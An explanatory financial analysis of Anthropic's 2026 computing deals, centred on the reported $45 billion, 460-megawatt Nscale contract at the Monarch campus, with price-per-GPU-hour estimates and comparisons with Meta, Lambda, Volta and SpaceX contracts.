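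Lambda's chain is longer because Hut 8 is building the data centre in Nueces County, Texas, and Nvidia will lease it. Lambda will pay Nvidia for access and then sell the computing to Anthropic, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Signs $35 Billion Cloud Computing Deal With Nvidia-Backed Lambda*, a report from the news agency AFP. Nvidia would also supply the chips, and it is an investor in both Lambda and Anthropic. In July, Hut 8 announced a 15-year, $9.8 billion lease for 352 megawatts at the site without naming the tenant, according to w.media's *Anthropic strikes US$ 35 billion cloud deal with Lambda* (2026).

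The evidence for these agreements varies. Anthropic or the supplier announced every deal from Fluidstack to AMD by name. Bitdeer and Riot published their contracts but described the customer only as a leading AI lab. Bloomberg identified it as Anthropic in both cases, according to Verdict and The Block's *Riot Platforms stock jumps 25% after-hours on $9.1 billion AI deal* (2026). Unnamed sources first revealed the Nscale and Lambda deals, and a source confirmed both to AFP. At the start of September, none of the companies in the Lambda deal had commented on it.

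### Four chip designs and smaller suppliers

Anthropic now has agreements for chips designed by Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD. Tom Brown, its chief compute officer, said in the AMD announcement that this variety lets the company match each job to the hardware that suits it. Anthropic also doesn't have to wait for any one supplier to make enough chips, and it can use competition between suppliers to negotiate prices. But engineers have to adapt the software to each design. Under the AMD agreement, the two companies will work on this together for several years, using Claude to improve the software for AMD's GPUs.

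Anthropic made its biggest deals with hyperscalers between November and April, then turned to a bitcoin miner and three neoclouds in August. It had already made deals with smaller companies. Its deal with Fluidstack came before the hyperscaler deals, and CoreWeave had agreed to supply capacity from later in 2026, according to Converge Digest's *CoreWeave Signs Multi-Year Infrastructure Deal with Anthropic*. The four August deals total about 1.1 gigawatts, far less than the 10 gigawatts Anthropic arranged with Google and Amazon in April.

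Smaller suppliers could offer capacity on a fairly definite timetable, starting with Volta's first halls at the end of 2026, but some had almost no track record. The Decoder's *Anthropic locks in $10 billion of compute from Volta* reports that former asset managers founded Volta only in early 2026. J.P. Morgan and another bank are expected to arrange about $1.3 billion in letters of credit, which are promises to pay if Volta doesn't. Volta's landlord, Bitdeer, can end the lease if this support isn't arranged.

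Riot was also waiting for a credit guarantee on its lease, even though its tenant was reportedly Anthropic, which investors had valued at about $965 billion in May. Riot was using a $573 million interim loan from Morgan Stanley. A large valuation doesn't necessarily satisfy a building's lenders, because it depends on what shareholders expect, and lenders on a 20-year lease need a tenant that can pay the rent until 2048. Nscale would also have to persuade lenders to provide a much larger sum.

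### How easily Anthropic could leave

The agreements differ most in how easily either side can leave. SpaceX and Anthropic can each end their agreement on 90 days' notice, so at the full price Anthropic is committed to about $3.75 billion at any one time, out of a headline total of about $45 billion. SpaceX also has its own AI models to train, and if it wanted the computers back, Anthropic would have three months to find replacements.

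Anthropic's contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft are much more binding. Anthropic owes each of them a minimum payment whether or not it uses the computing, according to AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion in Signed AI* (2026), which draws on the November version of Anthropic's prospectus. Anthropic can end a contract if the supplier commits a serious breach and fails to fix it. With Microsoft, it can also end the agreement for certain blocks of capacity if they don't arrive. These are effectively take-or-pay terms, so Anthropic bears most of the risk that demand will fall.

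Nscale's contract with Anthropic falls between these two types. It runs for a fixed six years, so Anthropic can't leave just because it finds something cheaper, but it sets deadlines that Nscale has to meet.

### What Nscale added

The Nscale contract is for 460 megawatts, more than the Volta and Riot deals combined and about a third more than the Lambda deal, but far less than the Amazon or Google agreements. Its value to Anthropic depends more on the kind of capacity it provides than on its size.

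About three quarters of the capacity Anthropic had arranged since October 2025 comes from Google and Amazon, which mainly supply chips of their own design. Of the agreements with published terms, only those with Microsoft, Volta and Nscale specify Vera Rubin, and Microsoft's also includes the older Grace Blackwell. The Nscale building would give Anthropic about three and a half times as much Vera Rubin capacity as Volta's, all on one site. A single large cluster is useful for training a model because thousands of chips have to exchange results constantly, and long distances slow those exchanges.

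The Nscale deal also leaves Anthropic with less to organise, because Nscale is to supply the buildings, the chips and the electricity. Anthropic has to find buildings to house AMD's chips, and it also has to find chips for Riot's building.

Monarch also differs in having its own power plant, though this is not clearly an advantage. Riot's and Bitdeer's sites use the public grid and already have their connections. Monarch doesn't have to wait for a grid connection, but Nscale did not yet have the air permit for the plant's engines when Anthropic signed.

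The Nscale deal couldn't help with the shortage of spring 2026, because the first chips at Monarch aren't due until late 2027. By then Google's new TPUs and AMD's first gigawatt should also be arriving. Anthropic will need all of this capacity if demand keeps growing, but if demand slows or newer models need less computing, it will be paying for several large blocks at once without needing them all, a risk that Channel Insider also raises.

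The contract protects Anthropic against losing capacity elsewhere. The SpaceX agreement ends in May 2029 at the latest, while six years of service at Monarch would last until about the end of 2033. Some of the capacity Anthropic is renting from Nscale could therefore eventually replace computers it already uses.

### $517 billion, and still behind OpenAI

On 6 September 2026 The Information estimated that Anthropic had signed up to $517 billion of computing deals in 11 months. They covered at least 14.8 gigawatts, on top of the 1 to 2 gigawatts that the company already had. The figure has since appeared in many places, but it isn't Anthropic's own. As Parekh points out, reporters added it up from public statements and earlier news stories. (Anthropic's prospectus later gave a broader total of $900.9 billion for purchases and leases, mostly of computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s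 $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).)

In Parekh's breakdown of the estimate, Amazon and Google account for more than $300 billion, Lambda and Nscale for $80 billion, Fluidstack for $50 billion, SpaceX for up to $45 billion and Microsoft for at least $30 billion. Amazon's share is a little over $100 billion, so Google's must be close to $200 billion. Anthropic didn't give that price when it announced the Google deal.

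Those five items add up to at least $505 billion, which leaves $12 billion or less for everything else, but Volta and Riot alone come to about $19 billion. AMD's 2 gigawatts of chips could cost around $70 billion if they were as expensive as the chips in Monarch's planning documents. So the estimate must leave out some deals or count them only in part, and it probably includes little or nothing for AMD. It overcounts SpaceX by including three years of payments that either side could stop within three months.

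The $517 billion looks less startling when spread over ten years, at about $52 billion a year. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, or close to $40 billion at an annual rate, according to Josh You's analysis for the research group Epoch AI, *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. It spent $433 million in all of 2023.

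In April, OpenAI told investors that it meant to have 30 gigawatts of capacity by 2030, about twice what Anthropic had arranged, and it later forecast spending of roughly $750 billion by then. Its run-rate revenue was lower, at just over $40 billion in July against more than $65 billion for Anthropic in early September, although Parekh warns that the two companies count revenue differently.

The comparison favours OpenAI, because its figures are forecasts and Anthropic's come from agreements it had already made. Some of OpenAI's capacity was still at an early stage. Its 3.2-gigawatt data centre in Georgia should open in 2028. In the summer of 2026 it was still hoping to start building a 10-gigawatt one in Ohio, for which it might need Nvidia to guarantee as much as $250 billion of debt.

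AIStockWire compares the companies on a more equal basis by counting signed contracts at face value for both. In mid-November its totals were $730.4 billion for OpenAI and $671.5 billion for Anthropic, about 8% less. It classed $441.7 billion of Anthropic's total as non-cancelable, though Anthropic can still leave some of those contracts if the supplier fails to perform. Most of OpenAI's contracts have no published cancellation terms, so it's hard to tell how much of its total it would have to pay.

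## 26 August 2026: the agreement as it was reported

News of the Nscale agreement came out on Wednesday 26 August 2026, through a stock exchange notice in Oslo and reporters citing unnamed sources. The notice established that Nscale had signed a very large contract for Monarch. Only the reporters named Anthropic and gave the contract's length and capacity.

### Who reported what

Bloomberg first reported the deal with Anthropic, citing people familiar with the matter, according to Channel Insider. CNBC then confirmed the story with two people who wanted to stay anonymous because the details were confidential, according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic and Nscale strike $45 billion cloud deal*. Reuters had one source of its own, according to Data Centre Review's *Anthropic reportedly behind Nscale’s $45bn AI compute contract*.

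Aker, Nscale's Norwegian shareholder, published its notice at 6:46 p.m. Oslo time, which was early afternoon in New York. Bloomberg's story was out by 9 p.m., when the Norwegian news agency NTB summarised it in an item carried by Teknisk Ukeblad. It isn't clear whether the notice or Bloomberg's story came first.

The three news organisations may have spoken to some of the same people, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent reports would be. But the price and site they reported matched Aker's notice, and Nscale is unlikely to have had two $45 billion contracts for the same campus. It was therefore fairly safe to identify Anthropic as the customer, even without a document to confirm it.

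Neither company confirmed the agreement, and neither replied immediately to questions for PYMNTS's *Anthropic Escalates Cloud Spending With $45 Billion Nscale Agreement*. According to ITPro's *Reports*, Nscale's spokesperson said a day later that the company couldn't confirm the details, and Anthropic still hadn't replied.

ITPro says CNBC's sources were "at the companies", but OODA Loop's summary says only that they had knowledge of the matter, which could also include people at a bank, a lender or a supplier. Both companies were preparing to go public, so people at either one had a reason to want the deal reported.

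### What Aker put on record

Aker filed its two-sentence notice under Norway's Securities Trading Act and the EU's Market Abuse Regulation, which require listed companies to publish information that could move their share price. A company can face penalties for a misleading notice, so this one is stronger evidence than an ordinary press release.

Nscale made up 24.6% of Aker's portfolio at the end of June, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Aker is making a splash in Oslo with a major contract*. A contract that changed Nscale's prospects therefore mattered to Aker's shareholders. The article puts Aker's stake in Nscale at 9.3%, a figure from Aker's website that predates the March funding round.

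| Term | In Aker's notice | From unnamed sources |
|---|---|---|
| Value | About $45 billion | About $45 billion |
| Site | Monarch | Monarch, first of three buildings |
| Customer | Undisclosed | Anthropic |
| Length | Not given | Six years |
| Capacity | Not given | About 460 megawatts |
| Chips | Not given | Nvidia Vera Rubin |
| Start | Not given | Late 2027 |

The chips and starting date in the last two rows had some support from elsewhere, since Nscale had given the same details in March when it announced Microsoft's letter of intent for the whole first phase. A new tenant could have asked for something different, but the sources were describing the plan Nscale had already published.

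### The first building

The reported capacity also fits that plan, since it is about as much as Nscale has for sale in one building. Anthropic would therefore be taking all of the first building. The servers in the other two would get power in 2028, according to ServerNews' *Anthropic заплатит Nscale $45 млрд за аренду облачных ИИ-мощностей* (2026), a Russian summary of Bloomberg's report.

As the first tenant, Anthropic gets the earliest capacity on the campus. Its building will also be the first in which Nscale runs its engines, batteries and cooling together at this scale. Later tenants would benefit from whatever Nscale learns there.

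The first chips are due in late 2027, and filling the building could take many months. Microsoft's plan for the site also had Nscale delivering the computers in stages. A delay to the later stages could leave Anthropic short of capacity well into 2028, even if Nscale delivers the first chips on time.

Bloomberg's comparison with 345,000 American homes works out at about 1.3 kilowatts per home, averaged over day and night. West Virginia has a little over 700,000 households, so one tenant in one building would use about as much electricity as half the state's households.

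Anthropic rents all of Colossus 1, a data centre already running with a little over 300 megawatts. The planned Nscale building would have about one and a half times that capacity. CoreWeave, a much older company than Nscale, had about 850 megawatts across more than 43 data centres in February, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). That is an average of about 20 megawatts each. Nscale is proposing to put more than half of CoreWeave's February capacity in a single building.

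### Inside a Vera Rubin rack

Vera Rubin is Nvidia's successor to Blackwell Ultra. Nscale plans to install it in NVL72 racks, cabinets that each hold 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 Vera processors. The Vera processors prepare data and direct the GPUs' work. Each GPU has 288 gigabytes of fast memory.

A large AI model doesn't fit on one GPU, so engineers divide it among many. Those GPUs exchange partial results repeatedly while the model produces an answer. Nvidia's NVLink connections between all 72 GPUs in the rack are fast enough for software to treat them almost as one large processor. Links between racks are slower, so engineers try to keep the most frequent exchanges inside a rack.

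Nvidia says a Rubin GPU can do up to five times as much computing as a Blackwell GPU when a model is answering questions, and 3.5 times as much in training. It also claims that, for some models, a token can cost a tenth as much to produce and training needs a quarter as many GPUs.

These are Nvidia's best cases. The fivefold gain applies to arithmetic with four-bit numbers, which are quick to process but imprecise, and not every job can use them. The comparison is also with the original Blackwell. Rubin's immediate predecessor, Blackwell Ultra, had already raised the four-bit speed by about half, so Rubin's gain over it is closer to 3.3 times.

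The gain is even smaller for a customer renting a fixed number of megawatts, because the new racks use more electricity. A Blackwell rack draws roughly 120 to 130 kilowatts, and Measured AI estimates that a Vera Rubin rack draws 180 to 220. Even if Nvidia's fivefold figure held in practice, each kilowatt would deliver about three times as much computing as with the original Blackwell, which would still be a large improvement.

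One rack uses 200 kilowatts, as much electricity as about 150 homes, and the building would hold roughly 2,000 racks. Nearly all of that electricity turns into heat, far more than fans could remove from such a small space, so Nvidia cools the racks with liquid that flows through metal plates fixed to the chips.

The liquid can enter the rack at up to 45°C. Outdoor air in West Virginia is cooler than that all year, so Nscale could cool the liquid mostly with outdoor radiators instead of refrigeration, which uses a lot of power. The difficult part is building thousands of connections that don't leak. Nscale has already had trouble with leaks at Glomfjord.

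Nvidia said in January 2026 that Vera Rubin was in full production and that its partners would sell systems from the second half of the year. SiliconANGLE reports that CoreWeave expanded a contract with Meta in April to include some of the first Vera Rubin installations. Volta planned to open its first halls for Anthropic at the end of 2026, also with Vera Rubin chips.

Monarch's first racks are due about a year after that. If Nvidia's deliveries slipped by a few months, Nscale could still open on time, provided it had kept its place in the queue. Getting enough racks may be harder than getting the first ones, because Nscale needs about 2,000 for this building alone and is competing with much larger customers. Nvidia owns shares in Nscale, so it has a reason to help, but Nscale still has to find the money for the racks.

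### Six years with one generation of chips

Nvidia now releases new AI hardware about once a year. It has published plans to release Rubin Ultra, a more powerful version of Rubin, in the second half of 2027 and a new design called Feynman in 2028. Anthropic's chips could therefore have a successor on sale by the time Nscale switches them on, and they could be several generations old when the contract ends around 2033.

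Anthropic could be at a disadvantage if computing gets cheaper while the price it pays stays the same. Suppose the market price of a given amount of computing halves every two years. Two years into the contract, a competitor could rent the same computing for half of what Anthropic pays, and after four years for a quarter. Anthropic would have to either absorb the difference or charge its customers more than its competitors do.

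In return, Anthropic gets a large block of capacity. Once Nscale has delivered it, other companies can't outbid Anthropic for it. This is valuable because Anthropic had to limit its customers' use of Claude only months earlier. If the shortage lasts, the price of computing may not fall as it does in the example, and a fixed price could be a bargain.

A long commitment also helps Nscale finance the building, because it can borrow against the commitment. According to Epoch AI, investors seem willing to lend on this basis for Anthropic's leases of Google's chips and the data centres to house them, at least when a more established company takes on part of the risk.

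That condition could be a problem for a company as young as Nscale. A two-year contract would make borrowing even harder, because Nscale would have to repay most of the chips' cost within two years or persuade lenders that it could find another tenant.

Old chips can also stay useful for longer than the yearly release schedule suggests. In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent Colossus 1, where some of the GPUs are H100s, which Nvidia introduced in 2022. The company could train its newest models elsewhere and use the ageing Vera Rubin chips to answer customers' questions, as long as that work was worth more than the chips' electricity and upkeep. Anthropic made the Colossus deal during a severe shortage, though, and old chips would be much less attractive if new ones were plentiful.

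The six-year term also splits the risk that the GPUs may lose value as they age. Anthropic bears most of that risk during the contract, because it has already agreed to a price. Afterwards, Anthropic can leave, and Nscale has to find a use for six-year-old GPUs. A longer contract would have moved more of the risk to Anthropic, probably in exchange for a lower yearly price.

### First reactions

The notice came out after the Oslo exchange had closed for the day, and Aker's shares rose on the news when trading resumed. That brought their gain since January to about 110%, Il Sole 24 Ore reports. Data Centre Review described the deal as giving Nscale a major customer for Monarch as it prepared for a possible listing in the United States.

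The cost also looked manageable if Anthropic grew as forecast. The company projected revenue of $190 billion to $200 billion in 2028, according to earlier reports cited by Verdict. Nscale's contract averages about $7.4 billion a year, or roughly 4% of that. If revenue stayed at the $47 billion run rate that Verdict gives for the time of the deal, the contract would be a serious expense, at nearly 16% of revenue.

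Newsquawk's more cautious *Anthropic to lease Nscale data centre for USD 45bln* argued that the deal's structure mattered more than the headline sum, because Anthropic would bear more of the risk under a fixed obligation and Nscale would bear more under a flexible one. It likened such commitments to the take-or-pay contracts long used in energy and commodities. The first reports gave little indication of which kind Anthropic had signed.

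Forkast News focused on two points: Nscale was founded only in May 2024, and Microsoft had withdrawn from the same site without a penalty. Anthropic's contract was firmer than Microsoft's letter of intent, but it still left doubt about whether Nscale could build the site.

TNW had questioned Nscale's finances three weeks earlier. Nscale was telling potential investors that it had $51 billion of contracted revenue, but it had booked only about $100 million in a recent quarter. The new agreement became Nscale's largest contract and widened the gap between contracted and booked revenue. Data Centre Review noted that the $51 billion might already include the agreement. It probably did not, because Nscale later gave a total of $103.4 billion for the end of August, which is closer to the almost $96 billion reached by adding Anthropic's $44.6 billion to the $51 billion.

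ITPro cited an estimate from the accounting firm EY that the Monarch data centre would make up more than a third of Mason County's economy once running. It also mentioned a report that 60% of homeowners in nearby areas had sold and moved rather than live beside the campus. The 60% figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many homes it covers, and some owners may have sold to the developer at a good price.

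## The price, and how it compares with Meta's contracts

Comparing the Nscale contract with others requires converting its $44.6 billion into a price per unit of computing. Meta is a natural comparison because it signed large contracts with neoclouds for Vera Rubin chips a few months before Anthropic did. Meta is also older than Anthropic and has much better credit.

### From $44.6 billion to a price per chip

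The price per megawatt-year is a contract's value divided by its length in years and its capacity in megawatts. Over six years, $44.6 billion comes to about $7.4 billion a year. Dividing that by 460 megawatts gives $16.2 million per megawatt-year. (The rounded $45 billion gives $7.5 billion a year and $16.3 million.)

A second measure is the price of one GPU for one hour. Nscale hasn't published the number of GPUs in Anthropic's building, but the March plan for Microsoft had about 319 per megawatt, by Data Centre Review's figures. At that density, the building would hold about 146,500 GPUs, each costing Anthropic about $50,700 a year, or about $5.80 for each of the year's 8,760 hours.

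The density comes from a plan that Microsoft abandoned, so it needs checking. In early August Nscale had 831 megawatts of capacity and nearly 289,000 GPUs running or under contract, according to TNW. ServerNews' *Nscale ввела в эксплуатацию два ЦОД и 25 тыс. ИИ-ускорителей* (2026) gives later totals of 1,370 megawatts and 461,000 GPUs. Anthropic's building accounts for most of the increase, which again works out at 319 GPUs per megawatt, so Nscale evidently still planned on the same density when Anthropic signed.

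The $5.80 also assumes that Anthropic uses every GPU all the time and that the whole building works from the first day. The table shows how the results change when one assumption is varied and the others stay the same.

| Assumption | Per megawatt-year | Per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Base case | $16.2 million | $5.80 |
| Anthropic uses the GPUs 80% of the time | $16.2 million | $7.20 per hour of use |
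| The building fills evenly over the first year, for the same total payment | $17.6 million | $6.30 |
| 10% fewer GPUs per megawatt | $16.2 million | $6.40 |
| 444 GPUs per megawatt | $16.2 million | $4.20 |
| 600 megawatts instead of 460 | $12.4 million | $5.80 |

The third row probably overstates the effect of a slow start. Nscale expects to be paid only as it delivers working capacity, according to EconoTimes' *Bloomberg Reports Anthropic, Nscale Talks on Second Computing Deal* (2026), so if chips arrive late, Anthropic should pay less as well as get less computing.

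The figure of 444 GPUs per megawatt comes from Nscale's site for Microsoft in Barstow, Texas, where it plans 104,000 GPUs in 234 megawatts, according to Computer Weekly's *AI factory builder Nscale announces another $2bn of funding*. Those GPUs are Blackwell Ultra chips, which need less power than Vera Rubin chips. Nscale is unlikely to fit as many Vera Rubin chips into each megawatt, so $4.20 is probably a lower limit.

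The last row uses the building's estimated peak demand, including cooling. That figure is fairer to compare with a contract that counts a whole site's power, because Anthropic's 460 megawatts probably cover little besides the computers.

Vera Rubin has no settled market rate to compare with the $5.80, because the systems are new and the largest early buyers negotiated in private. Older chips offer some indirect evidence. Nick Robbins of CoreWeave told The Information that Nvidia's V100 and A100, which both predate the H100, were still earning strong returns well beyond their expected lives. CoreWeave rents out old chips and has an interest in that view. If Robbins is right, Anthropic's fixed price is less likely to look too high towards the end of the contract.

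### What the price includes

Nscale's price of $16.2 million per megawatt-year covers a full computing service, including the chips. Riot's 20-year lease with Anthropic, which doesn't include AI chips, costs about $2.4 million per megawatt-year, and Hut 8's 15-year lease at the Texas site meant for Lambda costs about $1.9 million. These leases suggest that roughly $14 million of Nscale's price is for things other than the building, mostly the chips.

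Electricity is a small part of the price. If the equipment ran at full power all year, it would use about 4 million megawatt-hours. At an assumed $50 per megawatt-hour, that would cost about $200 million, less than 3% of Anthropic's annual payment. A mistake about who pays for the power would therefore have little effect on a comparison with another contract, but a mistake about who pays for the chips would make the comparison unreliable.

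The servers, building and electricity would probably cost Nscale about $5 billion a year, leaving about a third of Anthropic's payment for staff, repairs, interest and profit. At Measured AI's estimate of server prices, the servers in this building would cost $23 billion, or $3.8 billion a year over six years, assuming they have no resale value at the end. The building would add $0.9 billion a year at the rents above, and electricity would add $0.2 billion.

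That is close to normal for the business. The research firm SemiAnalysis puts an ordinary bare-metal cloud's gross margin, or the share of revenue left after the direct costs of the service, at around 30%. If the chips cost the lower price in Monarch's planning documents, however, nearly half of the payment would remain, and the contract would look expensive for Anthropic. The estimate is too rough to show whether Anthropic got a bargain or was overcharged, but it suggests that Nscale isn't selling at a loss to win a famous customer.

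### What Meta agreed to pay

Nebius, an Amsterdam neocloud, announced its larger agreement with Meta on 16 March 2026 (Nebius, 2026). Nebius will provide $12 billion of dedicated capacity on Vera Rubin chips at several locations over five years, starting in early 2027.

Meta also promised to buy up to $15 billion of additional capacity over five years, but Nebius intends to offer that capacity to other customers first and sell Meta what is left. The Information calls this a backstop because it effectively guarantees demand for what Nebius builds. The contract's $27 billion value is therefore a maximum, and Meta could pay less than half of it. Nebius already had a contract with Meta for about $3 billion over five years, according to Morgan Lewis (2026), the law firm that advised it.

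In April, CoreWeave agreed to supply Meta with computing capacity through December 2032 for about $21 billion. The capacity is also spread over several locations and includes some of the first Vera Rubin systems. Meta will use it mainly for inference, or running finished models to answer users.

Meta's earlier contract with CoreWeave was worth $14.2 billion, according to Machine Herald's *CoreWeave and Meta Expand AI Cloud Partnership to $35 Billion* (2026). An AI model writes Machine Herald's articles, so its figures should be checked against a second source. Insider Monkey's *Meta (META) Could Spend $62 Billion With CoreWeave (CRWV) and Nebius (NBIS)* puts Meta's possible spending with the two suppliers at more than $62 billion. Subtracting $27 billion for Nebius leaves about $35 billion for CoreWeave, which is consistent with the total in Machine Herald's title.

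Neither supplier said in its announcement how many megawatts Meta is getting, so Meta's price per megawatt can't be calculated. However, one can work out how many megawatts each contract would cover if Meta paid the same price per megawatt as Anthropic.

| Contract | Sum | Length | Chips | Start | Average per year | Capacity at Anthropic's price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nebius, dedicated | $12 billion | 5 years | Vera Rubin | Early 2027 | $2.4 billion | About 150 MW |
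| Nebius, backstop | Up to $15 billion | 5 years | Not specified | Not published | Up to $3 billion | About 185 MW |
| CoreWeave, April 2026 | About $21 billion | To December 2032 | Partly Vera Rubin | Not published | $3.5 billion | About 215 MW |

The CoreWeave row assumes service begins in January 2027. An earlier start would spread the $21 billion over more time and reduce the annual payment.

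The comparison depends heavily on the missing capacity figure. If the $12 billion Meta is paying Nebius covers 200 megawatts, Meta's price is $12 million per megawatt-year, about a quarter below Anthropic's. If it covers 120 megawatts, Meta's price is $20 million, about a quarter above Anthropic's.

Stan (2026), in *Meta signs new AI computing deals with data-centre firm Crusoe*, reports that Meta signed with a third supplier, Crusoe, for about 1.6 gigawatts in Texas and Missouri. The companies did not disclose the value, according to ServerNews' *Crusoe обеспечит Meta✴ 1,6 ГВт новых мощностей ЦОД* (2026). At Anthropic's price, 1.6 gigawatts would cost about $26 billion a year, while the buildings alone might rent for $3 billion to $4 billion, which is far too wide a range to give a useful estimate of Meta's price.

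In August and September 2026, no analyst appears to have published a direct comparison of Anthropic's and Meta's prices, probably because the capacity figures are missing.

### Contracts with both a price and a capacity

Contracts that don't involve Meta provide better evidence. Anthropic made two other agreements for a full computing service in August 2026, and the length and capacity of both are known. Nscale's company-wide figures also allow a rough estimate of what its other customers pay.

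| Contract | Average per year | Capacity | Per megawatt-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and Lambda | $5.8 billion | About 350 MW | $16.7 million |
| Anthropic and Nscale | $7.4 billion | About 460 MW | $16.2 million |
| Anthropic and Volta | $1.7 billion | 133 MW | $12.5 million |
| Nscale's other customers | About $10.7 billion | About 910 MW | About $11.8 million |

Lambda's price is within about 3% of Nscale's, and rounding in the reported capacities could account for the whole difference. News of the Lambda agreement came five days after news of the Nscale one, and both are six-year contracts for new data centres in the United States. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic and Nscale discussed another 460 megawatts in October for about $45 billion, which would be the same price again. Anthropic therefore seems to have paid the going rate for a company in its position that wanted a large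 American site in late summer 2026.

Anthropic's contract with Volta complicates that conclusion. It was also signed in August and covers Vera Rubin chips for six years, but it costs about 23% less than Nscale's. If Volta's GPU density matches Monarch's, Anthropic would pay about $4.50 per GPU-hour. Volta is using a building in Norway that Bitdeer already owned, while Nscale must build a data centre and a power plant. If Anthropic pays for Volta's electricity separately, the true gap is smaller, but at $50 per megawatt-hour, electricity would account for only about an eighth of it. Volta is also a new company and may have accepted a smaller profit to get its first large contract.

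The last row of the table comes from subtracting Anthropic's share from Nscale's totals. At the end of August Nscale had $103.4 billion of contracts covering 1.37 gigawatts, according to EconoTimes' *Nscale Filing Puts $103.4 Billion in Active and Contracted TCV* (2026). The Energy Mag reports that their average length was 5.7 years, which implies about $18 billion a year. Without Anthropic's share, that leaves about $10.7 billion a year for 910 megawatts. Rijo gives a combined value of up to $88.4 billion for Microsoft's and Anthropic's contracts, so Microsoft's part is about $43.8 billion, or three quarters of the value of Nscale's other contracts.

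Contract lengths may vary between customers, since 5.7 years is an average. The other contracts would cost $12.9 million per megawatt-year if they averaged five years and $10.8 million if they averaged six. Anthropic is paying between a quarter and a half more than these prices, which is the clearest sign that it got a worse price than a hyperscaler.

Some of Nscale's earlier contracts are for older, cheaper chips, which can explain part of the gap. But Vera Rubin chips already made up 194,000 of the nearly 289,000 GPUs in TNW's count from early August. If the older third cost half as much per GPU as the rest, Nscale's other customers would still be paying about $4.70 per hour for a Vera Rubin chip, compared with Anthropic's $5.80.

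Timing may matter more. Between early August and the end of the month, Nscale's contracts grew by about $52 billion and 539 megawatts. Without Anthropic's part, the increase was about $7.8 billion and 79 megawatts. That is $99 million per megawatt over the life of the contracts, almost the same as Anthropic's $97 million. The remaining amounts are small differences between rounded totals, so the match could be partly luck. Taken at face value, it means that other customers who signed late also paid the higher price. But The Energy Mag describes them as AI developers, and they, like Anthropic, probably have weaker credit than Microsoft. Nscale's totals therefore don't show how much of the higher price comes from signing late and how much from being a riskier customer.

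### Why SpaceX's price looks so high

Anthropic's agreement with SpaceX looks far more expensive than any of these. Dividing the full fee of $15 billion a year by the 300 megawatts at Colossus 1 gives $50 million per megawatt-year, three times Nscale's price. The Energy Mag's *Anthropic Secures 460 MW at Nscale Campus in $45 Billion Deal* treats the whole fee as rent for Colossus 1, which gives this figure.

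But the fee also covers capacity at Colossus II, and SpaceX hasn't said how many megawatts that includes. The price per megawatt would match Nscale's if Anthropic got about 930 megawatts in total, 630 of them at Colossus II.

The price difference is smaller per GPU than per megawatt. Colossus 1 has more than 220,000 GPUs, so even if the fee covered nothing else, Anthropic would pay about $7.80 per GPU-hour, only about a third more than at Monarch. If the fee also covered another 76,000 GPUs at Colossus II, the price would fall to $5.80. The two measures differ because Colossus 1 has about 730 GPUs per megawatt, more than twice Monarch's planned density. Many of its GPUs are older models that each use much less electricity.

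SpaceX's H100s also do much less work per hour than Vera Rubin GPUs, so SpaceX would be the more expensive supplier of computing even at the same hourly price.

Anthropic had reasons to pay extra for computers that were already running and that it could give up on 90 days' notice. The market research firm IDC (2026) says Anthropic chose SpaceX over CoreWeave, Lambda and Nebius to get a larger and more concentrated block of capacity.

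The AI news site ActuIA argues the opposite, that SpaceX set the price strategically low. It infers that the monthly fee is below the break-even point because SpaceX's AI computing business lost about $2.5 billion on revenue of about $800 million in the first quarter of 2026. But those figures imply costs of about $3.3 billion for the quarter, and Anthropic's full fee is $3.75 billion a quarter. The fee alone would have covered those costs, unless they rose a good deal when Anthropic began using the computers.

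SpaceX's price is a poor guide to what Anthropic should have paid Nscale. It was for immediate use of existing machines, under a contract that was easy to leave, and nobody outside the two companies knows how many machines there were.

### Whether Anthropic paid more than Meta

Meta's credit quality should lower its price. Robbins of CoreWeave told The Information that lenders will always finance contracts with investment-grade customers, meaning companies that rating agencies consider unlikely to default. Borrowing costs more without such a customer behind the loan. In April 2026 CoreWeave sold $1.75 billion of unsecured notes, backed by the company itself rather than by one contract, at 9.75% interest.

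A higher interest rate would have a fairly small effect on Anthropic's price. Suppose Nscale borrows $20 billion for Anthropic's building and repays it in equal payments over six years. At 10% interest instead of 7%, its payments would rise by about $400 million a year. If Nscale passed all of that on, Anthropic's price would rise by about $0.9 million per megawatt-year, or 5%. Weak credit can also stop a supplier from borrowing at all, and a higher price may not fix that.

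Contract length has the opposite effect, because Nebius has five years to earn back the cost of Meta's chips, while Nscale has six. Recovering $23 billion of servers in five years rather than six would add about $1.7 million per megawatt-year, around 10%. If Meta and Anthropic had equally good terms, the Nebius contract should cost more per year.

Paying early could lower the price for either company, because the supplier would have less to borrow, but only a very large payment would make much difference. If a customer paid $4 billion one year before service began, a supplier borrowing at 10% would save about $400 million, less than 1% of the value of Anthropic's contract.

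Meta also has more bargaining power. It has signed nearly 10 gigawatts of deals since early 2024, according to SemiAnalysis, and now gets most of its new capacity through other companies. It can spread its work over several smaller sites, as it does with Nebius and CoreWeave. Anthropic wanted 460 megawatts in one building. Fewer suppliers can offer that, and it is worth more for training large models.

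The chips are less likely to explain a difference in price, at least with Nebius, because Meta's contract with Nebius and Anthropic's with Nscale are both for Vera Rubin. But Meta's chips are due in early 2027 and Anthropic's in late 2027. Meta should pay more to get them earlier, while they are scarce, unless Nvidia raises its prices in the meantime.

Anthropic is probably paying about the same as Meta or somewhat more. It pays more than Nscale's other customers, which suggests that it also pays more than Meta, because most of that other business comes from Microsoft, which resembles Meta in size and credit. Nebius's shorter contract suggests the opposite. A gap of 10% in either direction would not be surprising, and a larger one can't be ruled out while the capacities are secret. Most of the uncertainty would disappear if Nebius published how many megawatts its $12 billion covers.

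## September 2026: what Nscale's prospectus revealed about the contract

Until mid-September 2026, only unnamed people had identified Anthropic as Nscale's customer at Monarch. On 18 September, Nscale published its S-1, the prospectus a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before selling shares to the public, and announced the filing the same day (Nscale, 2026). In the prospectus, Nscale named Anthropic, gave the contract's value and described its main conditions.

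Investors can sue a company, its directors and its banks over false statements in an S-1, so the filing is better evidence than anything published in August. The same threat encourages companies to list every risk they can think of, so a warning in a prospectus doesn't necessarily mean trouble is likely.

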